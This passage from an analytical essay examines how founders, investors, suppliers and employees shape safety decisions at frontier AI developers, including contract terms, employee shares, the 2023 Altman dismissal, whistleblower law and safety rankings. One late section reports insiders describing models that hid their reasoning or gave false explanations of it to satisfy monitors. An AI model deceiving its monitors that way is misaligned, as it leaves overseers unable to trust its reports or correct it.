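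Founders may also hear about problems sooner than a part-time committee does. There is no public sign that anyone told OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee about the warnings before the Hugging Face attack. A founder who works among the engineers might have asked about them. One DeepMind engineer described Brin to Nolan as "incredibly hands-on". But Brin came out of retirement to help Google catch up with its rivals, and a founder with that aim may not welcome reasons to slow down.

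There appears to be no public case of Zuckerberg or Musk giving up billions of dollars to hold back a dangerous model, though such a decision could easily stay secret. Musk also ended xAI's duty to consider the public, and his record includes the company's defence deal. None of this establishes that either man ignores safety warnings, but it does mean that the argument for founders as protectors rests mainly on what they could do.

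The size of these companies may protect the public more than their founders' intentions do. Larkspur AI, the invented company worth $100 billion, had a financial reason to risk a $1 trillion disaster because it could never lose more than it was worth. SpaceX was worth about $1.8 trillion at its listing price. At the same 1% chance of disaster, it could expect to lose $10 billion by releasing the model and $2 billion by waiting, so its shareholders should want to wait. This holds only if courts would make SpaceX pay for all the damage. A parent company often isn't liable for its subsidiary's debts, so keeping the AI business in a separate subsidiary could restore the incentive to take the risk. The advantage of size isn't specific to founder control, since Alphabet and now Anthropic are also worth more than $1 trillion.

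Relying on single founders also has a drawback when several companies are building dangerous models, because a cautious founder and a reckless one don't necessarily cancel out. In the earlier example, five developers each have a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, for a total of 9.6%. If one founder halves the risk at one company and another doubles it at a second, the total rises to 10.5%, because halving removes one percentage point while doubling adds two. A founder can lower a 2% risk by at most two points but can raise it by much more.

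A board or committee would make the most extreme decisions less likely if a few of its members could block a launch. It could still be reckless, and it would add little protection if all its members admired the founder. Meta or SpaceX could get some protection without ending founder control by giving a few directors the power to delay a model's launch and letting someone other than the founder appoint and remove those directors. Zuckerberg or Musk would have to agree to this arrangement and make it hard to cancel, since either could otherwise abolish it the first time the directors delayed a launch he wanted.

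## Investors and suppliers with little or no vote

Meta and Google can pay for much of their AI work with profits from other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have to raise money and rent computing power from outsiders. These outsiders often get little or no vote, but they can still influence a company that needs what they provide.

An investor can promise money in stages, each with a condition such as a revenue target, or decline to join the next funding round. A supplier with an exclusive contract can delay or ration what it supplies. Either may also negotiate a share of the AI company's revenue or a licence to use its models. A licence strengthens the holder's position in a dispute, because the holder can keep using the models if the relationship breaks down.

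A contract shows what an investor or supplier could do, but other evidence, such as internal messages or a collapsed deal, is needed to show that one of them applied pressure. Unused power can also matter, because executives may avoid decisions they expect an investor or supplier to punish. Outsiders can rarely detect this.

### SoftBank's condition

In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, with $30 billion of its own money and $10 billion from other investors. SoftBank paid $7.5 billion in April and planned to pay the other $22.5 billion by the end of the year. But if OpenAI hadn't completed its restructuring by then, SoftBank could cut its own investment to $20 billion, according to Fortune (2025), and OpenAI would have had to find other investors for the remaining $10 billion. The backers received notes that would convert into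 ordinary equity after the restructuring, NBC Philadelphia reported, so all of them had a reason to want it finished.

OpenAI had already announced its plan to restructure three months before the condition, but the condition made missing the deadline very expensive. This probably weakened OpenAI's bargaining position with anyone who could hold up the deal, including the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who used that power to obtain safety commitments.

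In May 2025, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, and SoftBank still paid in full. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* dates the last payment to December 26, 2025, two months after the restructuring closed, and puts its stake at about 11%. According to The Information, SoftBank had told its shareholders in April that it could reduce the investment, but there is no public sign that it threatened to do so during the negotiations with OpenAI. It evidently accepted a structure in which the nonprofit still chose the directors.

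### Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI

Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by early 2025 and owned about 27% of it after the restructuring. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft's formal rights over OpenAI's governance were mostly the usual protections for a financial investor. Early agreements let Microsoft appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreement dropped that right.

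Microsoft got much more from its contracts on computing and technology. OpenAI (2026) announced the current terms in April 2026:

| | 2023 agreement | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive, but not covering artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Computing power | Microsoft was the exclusive supplier | Microsoft is the primary cloud provider, but OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud |
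| Revenue share | Each company paid the other | OpenAI pays Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap; Microsoft pays nothing |
| If OpenAI built AGI | OpenAI would keep the exclusive rights to it | Payments to Microsoft would continue |

OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, up to a total that the companies haven't disclosed. This gives Microsoft a reason to prefer early releases. If a delay costs OpenAI $5 billion in sales, Microsoft receives $1 billion less that year, even if OpenAI is losing money. Microsoft gets that money later if OpenAI's payments still reach the cap by 2030, but loses it permanently if they don't.

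*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that, before its restructuring, OpenAI had promised that licences for AGI would benefit the nonprofit and humanity instead of investors. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contractual definition of AGI was unchanged. In April, they agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026) and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both interpret this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

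Without the clause, the companies have less reason to fight over whether a model counts as AGI. That fight would have been more about money than danger. But the change removes a limit on what an investor can gain from the most powerful models. It is unclear from OpenAI's announcement whether Microsoft could use a model after the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee had halted its release. If it could, the committee's decision might not keep the model off the market.

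### How Microsoft used its influence

The CMA read internal documents from Microsoft and OpenAI, so its decision is unusually good evidence of how such a partnership works. It found that Microsoft had sometimes used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy. It also found that Microsoft's control of computing power had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. The CMA blacked out most of the details at the companies' request.

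In the first half of 2023, OpenAI talked to Microsoft about possibly collaborating with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, but the published text doesn't establish that Microsoft refused. The company seems to have built its product with OpenAI's standard developer tools instead. When Apple wanted ChatGPT features on its devices, Microsoft appears to have been content for OpenAI to make the deal.

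OpenAI's account changed during the inquiry. It first told the CMA that Microsoft couldn't even materially influence its policy. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used these potential means of influence. OpenAI may have had its own reasons for the change, since the two companies renegotiated their computing terms a few months later.

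Microsoft used its position most visibly in November 2023, without relying on a contractual right. It learned of Sam Altman's dismissal less than an hour before OpenAI's board announced it. Two days later Microsoft said it had hired Altman, and on November 21 it confirmed that it would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join him, so the staff threatening to resign had jobs available. The CMA thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support, but it called Microsoft an influential actor rather than a driver of these events, because executives and staff had also applied pressure.

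The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but could not control it. The CMA therefore had no power to review the partnership under UK merger law, though it stressed that competition concerns might still exist. None of the legible examples shows Microsoft pressing OpenAI to release a model sooner or test it less. This is only mildly reassuring, because the CMA was investigating competition and had no particular reason to look for pressure over safety.

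Microsoft's influence over OpenAI has since weakened. Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to use large amounts of Amazon's own AI chips. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft. When a developer has several backers, each one will find it harder to pressure the developer.

### Anthropic's suppliers as shareholders

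Amazon and Google have almost no vote at Anthropic, but they have made large gains on paper. Lichtenberg calculates that Amazon had invested about $18 billion for its 14.6% stake, worth $161 billion at the listing price, and Google about $33 billion for its 13.4%, worth $147 billion. If Amazon converted all its remaining loans to Anthropic into shares, it would own 23.6%. An ownership limit prevents this for now, but Amazon can waive it.

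Seven companies also bought $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale alongside the listing. Google and Nvidia committed $10 billion each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). The chip companies AMD and Broadcom paid $2.5 billion and about $1 billion respectively, and Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners bought the rest.

Some of the same companies have promised Anthropic more money on certain conditions. The terms in the table come mainly from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The amounts for Google and AMD are updated for their purchases at the listing.

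| Company | Further money promised | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Up to $10 billion | Anthropic meets revenue targets for the previous twelve months and conditions in some computing contracts |
| Amazon | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion | Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity |
| AMD | Up to $2.5 billion | Delivery and deployment of AMD's chips reach set milestones |
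| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion in loans | Anthropic uses the loans only to pay rent on equipment leased from Broadcom |

Google's revenue targets are the condition most directly relevant to model releases. Suppose Larkspur AI, the invented company, can draw $5 billion from an investor only if its revenue for the past year reaches $10 billion. It expects $10.5 billion, but delaying a risky model would reduce this to $9.5 billion. By delaying, Larkspur would lose $1 billion in sales and, at least for a while, access to the $5 billion. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded Google's targets, and it now has so much cash that losing access to $10 billion wouldn't be a disaster. The conditions set by Amazon and AMD reward Anthropic for installing more chips, which doesn't require it to release a model early.

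Outsiders can't tell how close Anthropic is to missing a target in its contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the public copies omit Google's revenue targets and the capacity that Amazon requires. The Broadcom loans carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic takes them out during what the contract calls a breach period. The interest is added to the debt each quarter, so a 9% loan would double in just under eight years if Anthropic repaid nothing.

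The US Federal Trade Commission's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. It found that the developers had to spend a large portion of each investment on the investor's cloud services, which the commission's staff called "circular spending". Investors could also get confidential technical and financial information, and in some cases consultation rights or exclusive terms. The staff warned that the contracts could make it harder for developers to change suppliers, but did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

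The sums have grown much larger since then. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Each commitment is several times what that company has invested in Anthropic. Customers who bought Claude through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds provided about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the cloud companies keep a fee on those sales. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry when she chaired the agency, told Axios in November that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that worried regulators.

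However, not all of these conflicts create pressure to release models quickly. Google can collect its minimum payments whether or not Anthropic releases a new model, and some customers tired of waiting for Claude would buy Google's Gemini instead. Google therefore has less reason to oppose a delay than an investor who owns only Anthropic shares. A more likely problem is that a cloud company will give its own models priority when chips are scarce, which Anthropic's prospectus lists as a risk.

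SpaceX has more direct leverage over Anthropic. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX for about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available, and either company can cancel the agreements with 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. SpaceX also sells competing models. Zinner cautions that suppliers' contractual rights don't show that any of them has pressured Anthropic, and there appears to be no public evidence that one has.

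### Computing bills that Anthropic must pay anyway

Large bills can push a company to release products even if none of its backers asks it to. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. That is slightly less than the $70.7 billion in commitments due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, and Anthropic also has to pay its staff.

Anthropic can't easily reduce these bills. Its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft come to $276.2 billion over the life of the contracts, and it owes them even if it uses less capacity, so a safety pause would not postpone them. It can end the contracts early only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, adds that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, so a late data centre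 would postpone some of the cost.

Anthropic's customers have much more freedom. Roughly 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, as quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

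Fixed payments make it more expensive to delay a release. Suppose Larkspur expects a new model to bring in $3 billion over six months and to need $1 billion of computing power. If Larkspur rents chips only when it needs them, a six-month delay costs $2 billion, because Larkspur loses the revenue but saves the rent. If it has already promised to pay for the chips, the delay costs the full $3 billion. The extra $1 billion gives executives a stronger reason to release the model on time, even though the model is no safer.

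Larkspur could recover some of that money by using the idle chips for research, including safety tests. Anthropic could do the same, and it already spends much more on computing for research than on serving customers. Its commitments may therefore discourage pausing training even more than delaying a release, since a long pause would leave many more chips idle.

Anthropic's cash weakens the pressure for now. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash before the listing, according to Mowshowitz, and the listing added about $117 billion. Together these would cover the $70.7 billion about three and a half times, so Anthropic could afford to delay a model by several months. But most of its roughly $900 billion in commitments falls due later. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), about $214 billion of these commitments is conditional or can be cancelled, but only about $4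 billion of that falls in the first year.

Anthropic would be freer to pause if it rented computing power for shorter periods, but it said the $5 billion of short-term capacity it used in the third quarter cost significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. It gave this as one of the two main reasons for an operating loss of $567 million.

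## Employee shares and employee influence

Frontier developers depend on a few thousand skilled people as much as on chips, and they pay many of these people partly in shares. An engineer with shares loses money if a delayed release lowers the share price. But the engineer can also threaten to quit, which executives may fear more than anything a part-time director could do.

### How staff earn and sell their shares

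An employee who is granted shares earns them gradually by staying at the company. This process, called vesting, commonly takes four years. Suppose Larkspur AI, the invented company, is worth $100 billion and has 100 million shares, so each is worth $1,000. It grants a new engineer 4,000 shares that vest evenly over four years. If she quits after two and a half years, she keeps 2,500 shares and gives up 1,500. At the original price, she keeps $2.5 million and loses $1.5 million. If the share price has tripled by then, the shares she gives up are worth $4.5 million. Unvested shares therefore make it expensive to resign in protest, especially from a company that is doing well.

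Even vested shares are hard to sell while a company is private, because there is no public market for them and the company usually has to approve any sale. Many private companies therefore organise tender offers, in which employees can sell some of their shares to investors or back to the company. The company chooses the date, helps set the price and decides who may take part.

OpenAI and Anthropic have run some very large ones. The OpenAI amounts in the table come from 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

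| Date | Company | Amount that staff sold | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI | $1.5 billion | Outside investors |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | Outside investors |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic | Less than the $5–6 billion investors wanted | Outside investors |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | About $7 billion | OpenAI itself |

Staff at the two companies had sold $14 billion of shares by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026), and OpenAI's August purchase brings the total to about $21 billion. The company valuation at which OpenAI's staff sold rose from $500 billion in October 2025 to $852 billion ten months later.

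In early February, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described Anthropic's plan to let some employees sell shares, and later that month Gülen (2026) reported that former staff could sell too. The sale fell short because many employees kept their shares in expectation of a stock market listing, according to Ben's Bites' *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation*. Waiting was the better choice financially, since Anthropic listed in November at more than three times the sale's $350 billion valuation.

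Employees still hold far more in shares than they have sold. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, gives a reported total of $232 billion for about 5,300 employees, an average of nearly $44 million. If that total includes the seven co-founders, the average for everyone else is closer to $17 million. Early employees must also hold far more than recent hires. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

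### Two opposite predictions

Owning shares may make employees resist precautions that cost the company money. If holding back a model for six months costs Larkspur $2 billion, its shares lose 2% of their value, and an engineer with 4,000 of them loses $80,000. The harm the delay might prevent would fall mostly on strangers, and one engineer's opinion would rarely decide the matter, so the engineer can easily go along with a release without feeling responsible for it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, which calls such employees "superstakeholders", takes roughly this view.

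The other prediction is that staff will use their power to demand caution. The people who could insist on another month of testing include those who understand the tests best, and rivals would hire most of them within days if they quit. Shares may even help, because an engineer who has already sold $10 million of stock can afford to resign on principle, while a colleague with a mortgage and no savings may not be able to.

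Both predictions can be true of the same person at different times. Staff have the most to lose from a falling price just before a tender offer or during a lock-up, a period after a listing when they have agreed not to sell. Once they have sold, a fall costs them less and they can manage without the job. If a company wanted its staff to speak freely about danger, it would do better to let them sell small amounts often than to make them wait for one very large payout. Some of them would also leave sooner, which is one reason companies like long vesting periods.

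Skills and wealth give staff power, but they don't determine what staff want. Google's employees won a promise in 2018 that the company would not build AI for weapons, but a few hundred employee signatures didn't stop its classified defence deal in 2026.

### What a founder loses when the price falls

The founders of Anthropic are also employees, and the money motive should be strongest for them. Lichtenberg puts each co-founder's holding at about 240 million Class A shares. At the listing price of $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), each holding is worth about $19.9 billion.

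Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of this. Suppose a safety decision cuts the share price by 10%:

| | Before the fall | After a 10% fall | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole holding | $19.9 billion | $17.9 billion | $2.0 billion |
| The 20% the founder keeps | $4.0 billion | $3.6 billion | $0.4 billion |
| The 80% pledged away | $15.9 billion | $14.3 billion | $1.6 billion |

The pledge cuts the founder's personal loss from $2.0 billion to $0.4 billion. A person with $3.6 billion can probably buy anything that a person with $4.0 billion can. Each founder also sold 3,378,378 shares in the listing for about $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), so none of them needs the share price to stay high to live well.

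But the charities' $1.6 billion still matters to a founder who cares about the charities. After the first few million dollars, even billions more hardly change a person's life, but a charity that treats malaria can keep treating more people as its budget grows. A committed donor may therefore mind losing pledged money more than losing money to spend. Jared Kaplan, one of the co-founders, has recalled that when he and Dario Amodei were doctoral students, they spent a car journey discussing which charitable causes do the most good. For people like that, a pledge replaces a selfish reason to want a high share price with an unselfish one, which they may feel less guilty acting on. The directors of the OpenAI Foundation face a similar temptation.

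The same applies to ordinary employees who donate their shares. Anthropic matches these gifts with its own Class N shares. If the match is one-for-one, the employee's chosen charity would lose twice as much from a 10% fall in the share price as it would without the match.

Until the pledged shares reach a charity, the founder still owns them, can change when to donate them, and enjoys whatever status comes with being worth $20 billion.

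Market swings make all of this less precise than the table suggests. Anthropic's first public trade was at $111.50, and the shares closed at $81.91 on November 24, three trading days later. That drop cut the paper value of 240 million shares by about $7.1 billion. A founder who stayed calm through it would probably not worry much about a delay that cut the share price by a few percent, though a founder watching rivals launch might worry about much more than the share price.

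### The dismissal of Sam Altman

What happened at OpenAI in November 2023 is still the clearest example of what staff can do to a board. On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The four were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner and Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman, and he quit the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

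Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing the directors to take Altman back. The talks failed, and late on Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. McDonnell and Rozenshtein write that the two men would have essentially rebuilt OpenAI inside Microsoft.

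The staff letter appeared on Monday, November 20. The signers said they might leave for Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. They also said the directors had told OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. The next day a senior Microsoft executive publicly promised to match their pay.

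By late Tuesday the board had given in. Altman returned as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined. Microsoft later received a non-voting seat, which it gave up in 2024.

### Why the staff signed

The financial explanation starts with a tender offer. When the board dismissed Altman, the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy shares from OpenAI's staff at a company valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the valuation earlier that year. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that after the dismissal, investors were pulling out of deals to buy staff shares and considering writing down their OpenAI stakes to zero. An employee who had expected to sell $3 million of shares within weeks might now sell none. Altman's return allowed the sale to go ahead, and it closed in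 early 2024.

This explanation fits the timing well, but the chapter says openly that it is speculating about what drove the events. Other explanations fit them too:

- **The board explained itself badly.** It gave staff almost no details of what Altman had done. People who liked their chief executive and heard no good reason for the dismissal had grounds to object, whatever they owned.
- **Staff thought OpenAI would collapse.** Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that employees were told there were only two options, Altman's immediate return or the destruction of the company. She was defending her own decision, but the letter itself mentions destruction.
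- **Staff wanted to keep working together.** McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that even engineers who care little for money, and worry about AI's risks, want to work on the most advanced systems. After Sunday night it seemed that this work might move to Microsoft.
- **It was awkward not to sign.** Once most colleagues had put their names to the letter, everyone could see who hadn't, and Altman looked increasingly likely to return as their boss.

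The near-unanimity makes it hard to separate these motives. OpenAI had roughly doubled its staff that year, so many signers would have had few vested shares, though the value of their unvested shares also depended on the company's survival. Nobody has published a list of signers in the order they signed, matched with their holdings, which would help a lot. If the largest holders signed first and the newest employees followed, money would look like the main cause.

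Microsoft's offer complicates the financial explanation. If the staff had carried out their threat, their OpenAI shares might have become nearly worthless, and it was unclear whether "matching" their pay would cover what those shares had been worth the week before. The staff either expected the board to give in, which seems more likely for most of them, or were willing to risk a great deal of money. The offer made the threat believable because all 700 people had jobs waiting for them.

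The episode is a poor test of whether shares make staff oppose caution, because the staff were not voting on a safety decision. OpenAI said in March 2024 that an outside law firm, WilmerHale, had found that the dismissal arose from a loss of trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which would connect the dispute more closely to safety. But the employees didn't know that when they signed, so their letter doesn't show how they would have voted on a safety decision.

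The episode does show that a legally powerful board could not uphold its decision once nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The staff could presumably have used the same threat to stop a reckless chief executive. Anthropic's staff have since gained a formal version of this power through Class E shares, which give them a say on certain changes to the company's structure.

### The exit agreements

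In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them for life from criticising the company, and also from admitting that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested shares.

Employees normally keep their vested shares when they leave, so Larkspur's engineer, leaving after two and a half years, would expect to keep the $2.5 million of shares she had already earned. Under terms like OpenAI's, she would have had to choose between that money and her right to say that the company was careless. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign OpenAI's terms, although he believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth.

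Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel shares or to exclude their owners from tender offers. People could fear these powers even if OpenAI never used them. The power to exclude owners from tender offers was almost as strong as the power to cancel their shares, because a share in a private company is worth little to someone who can never sell it.

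Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company. Kokotajlo kept his shares. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had also illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. That month, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms and said it would not enforce them.

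The agreements matter to the argument about ownership because they show a company using employees' shares to control what they said after they left. Former staff are among the few people who know how a developer makes safety decisions and are free to describe it. Their silence would have deprived regulators, and possibly OpenAI's directors, of warnings that no current employee wanted to give.

### Whistleblower protection

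Most whistleblower laws protect people who report a crime or a breach of regulations. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that this protection was too narrow because many of the dangers that worried them were legal. They asked companies to create anonymous ways to raise concerns with directors, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish criticism by withholding vested shares.

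California filled part of the gap with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The law prohibits a frontier developer from punishing certain employees who report that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also voids contracts that would prevent such reports. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with suitable authority. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel and share its reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter.

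That last duty could help directors who would otherwise hear only what executives choose to tell them. But the attack on Hugging Face came within weeks of the first warnings inside OpenAI, so a quarterly report could easily have arrived too late. An anonymous channel could have helped only if somebody had recognised the activity as dangerous enough to report.

The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed something alarming would have to rely on older laws. It also doesn't protect someone who takes a concern to a journalist. It defines a "catastrophic" risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill that would protect AI staff nationwide.

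Even a good law can't restore everything an employee may lose by speaking up. A court can order a company to reinstate a fired employee, but this takes time, and the employee may meanwhile miss a tender offer or a vesting date worth millions. The delay is far more expensive for an employee with a large shareholding than for one who earns only a salary.

### Staff action in 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let countries deliberately pace the automation of AI research, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

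Many of the signers must have held shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, so owning shares didn't stop them from signing. But they took a smaller step than the OpenAI staff who signed the 2023 letter, because they asked a government to act rather than threatening to leave their employer. A slowdown that applied to every company would also cost each one less than a delay it took alone, because rivals couldn't use the time to catch up. More than 90% of OpenAI's staff signed in 2023, whereas 1,100 is a small fraction of the people who work at AI companies. Anthropic alone employed about 5,300 by November.

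Executives soon used similar language. Amodei published an essay on pacing the frontier in September, and Anthropic's alignment lead quoted it and wrote that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for limits across the industry. The staff letter may have influenced them, or its signers may have said publicly what the executives already thought. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a refusal to take most such measures alone, so the letter doesn't appear to have led the company to commit to a significant sacrifice on its own.

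By November the worries were more specific. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that their employers could safely release their most powerful internal models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in some tests. Researchers described models that hid their reasoning or gave false explanations of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems could be solved, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models.

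Employees with direct knowledge of the risks told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Several at different companies thought executives no longer understood how serious the dangers were. This is nearly the opposite of what the financial explanation of November 2023 would predict. The report appeared on November 24, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Most Anthropic staff still couldn't sell their shares then, and would lose money if the company kept its best models private. But Mills doesn't identify the sources or their holdings, and people who speak anonymously give up far less than people who resign. The sources may also be unusually worried, since contented employees have less reason to call a reporter.

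OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and cited a recent model whose initial training the company had delayed to do more security work. That delay is better evidence of caution than any statement, but there is no public information on how long it lasted, what it cost, or whether employees had demanded it.

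There appears to be no public case of staff at either company jointly refusing to work on a model until it passed further tests. Such a refusal would use the power employees had in November 2023 for the opposite purpose, to slow a company down. Refusing may become easier at Anthropic in spring 2027, when many employees will be able to sell most of their shares and could resign without giving up money they have already earned.

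## Evidence on whether ownership changes safety conduct

Finding out whether one form of ownership generally makes companies more careful than another requires measuring many companies in the same way. A dismissal, a lawsuit or a staff letter can show only what people did at one company. Two groups have made such comparisons of AI developers, and economists have much larger samples from other industries.

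### How outsiders grade AI developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. The Institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous abilities to whistleblowing rules, and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The Institute converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them across six areas.

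*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses only documents. A safety framework is a company's written policy on which severe dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored firm promises higher than phrases like "we may consider", and at least two other researchers checked each score.

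| Developer | Owner or controller | Safety Index grade | Safety Index score | Framework score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust and founders | C+ | 2.66 | 34% |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit | C | 2.28 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | Parent company | C | 2.01 | 20% |
| Meta | Founder | D+ | 1.32 | 21% |
| Z.ai | Ordinary for-profit company | D- | 0.88 | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | Parent company | D- | 0.87 | No framework |
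| xAI | Founder, through SpaceX | F | 0.65 | 16% |
| DeepSeek | Founder | F | 0.47 | No framework |
| Mistral | Ordinary for-profit company | F | 0.33 | No framework |

Stelling and colleagues also scored G42 of Abu Dhabi (24%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), NVIDIA (16%), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so even the leaders left out many promises that some rival had already made.

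The two developers with unusual structures came first and second in both rankings. If scores were assigned at random, those two would take the top two places 1 time in 36 among the nine companies in the Safety Index, and 1 time in 66 among the twelve graded on their frameworks. Luck is therefore a poor explanation. But the two rankings aren't independent, because the Safety Index also grades frameworks, using SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence.

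The scores also vary widely among companies without a trust or a nonprofit. Google DeepMind is 1.68 points ahead of Mistral and 0.27 points behind OpenAI. Knowing that a developer is an ordinary for-profit company, or part of one, reveals very little about its grade.

The clearest difference is in who makes decisions and who checks them. On that part of the framework scoring, Anthropic got 49% and OpenAI 35%, compared with 15% for Meta and 12% for Google DeepMind. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive specifically responsible for risk. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release unless executives agree. A company that has set up a trust or a nonprofit has presumably already had to think about such questions, but G42, which has neither, scored 38%.

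### Different owners loosened the same promise

Changes to companies' frameworks show how they behave once a promise becomes inconvenient, which grades from a single moment don't show. The table draws mainly on the Future of Life Institute's comparison of the framework versions in force in mid-2026.

| Developer | Framework | Notable strengths or additions | What became looser |
|---|---|---|---|
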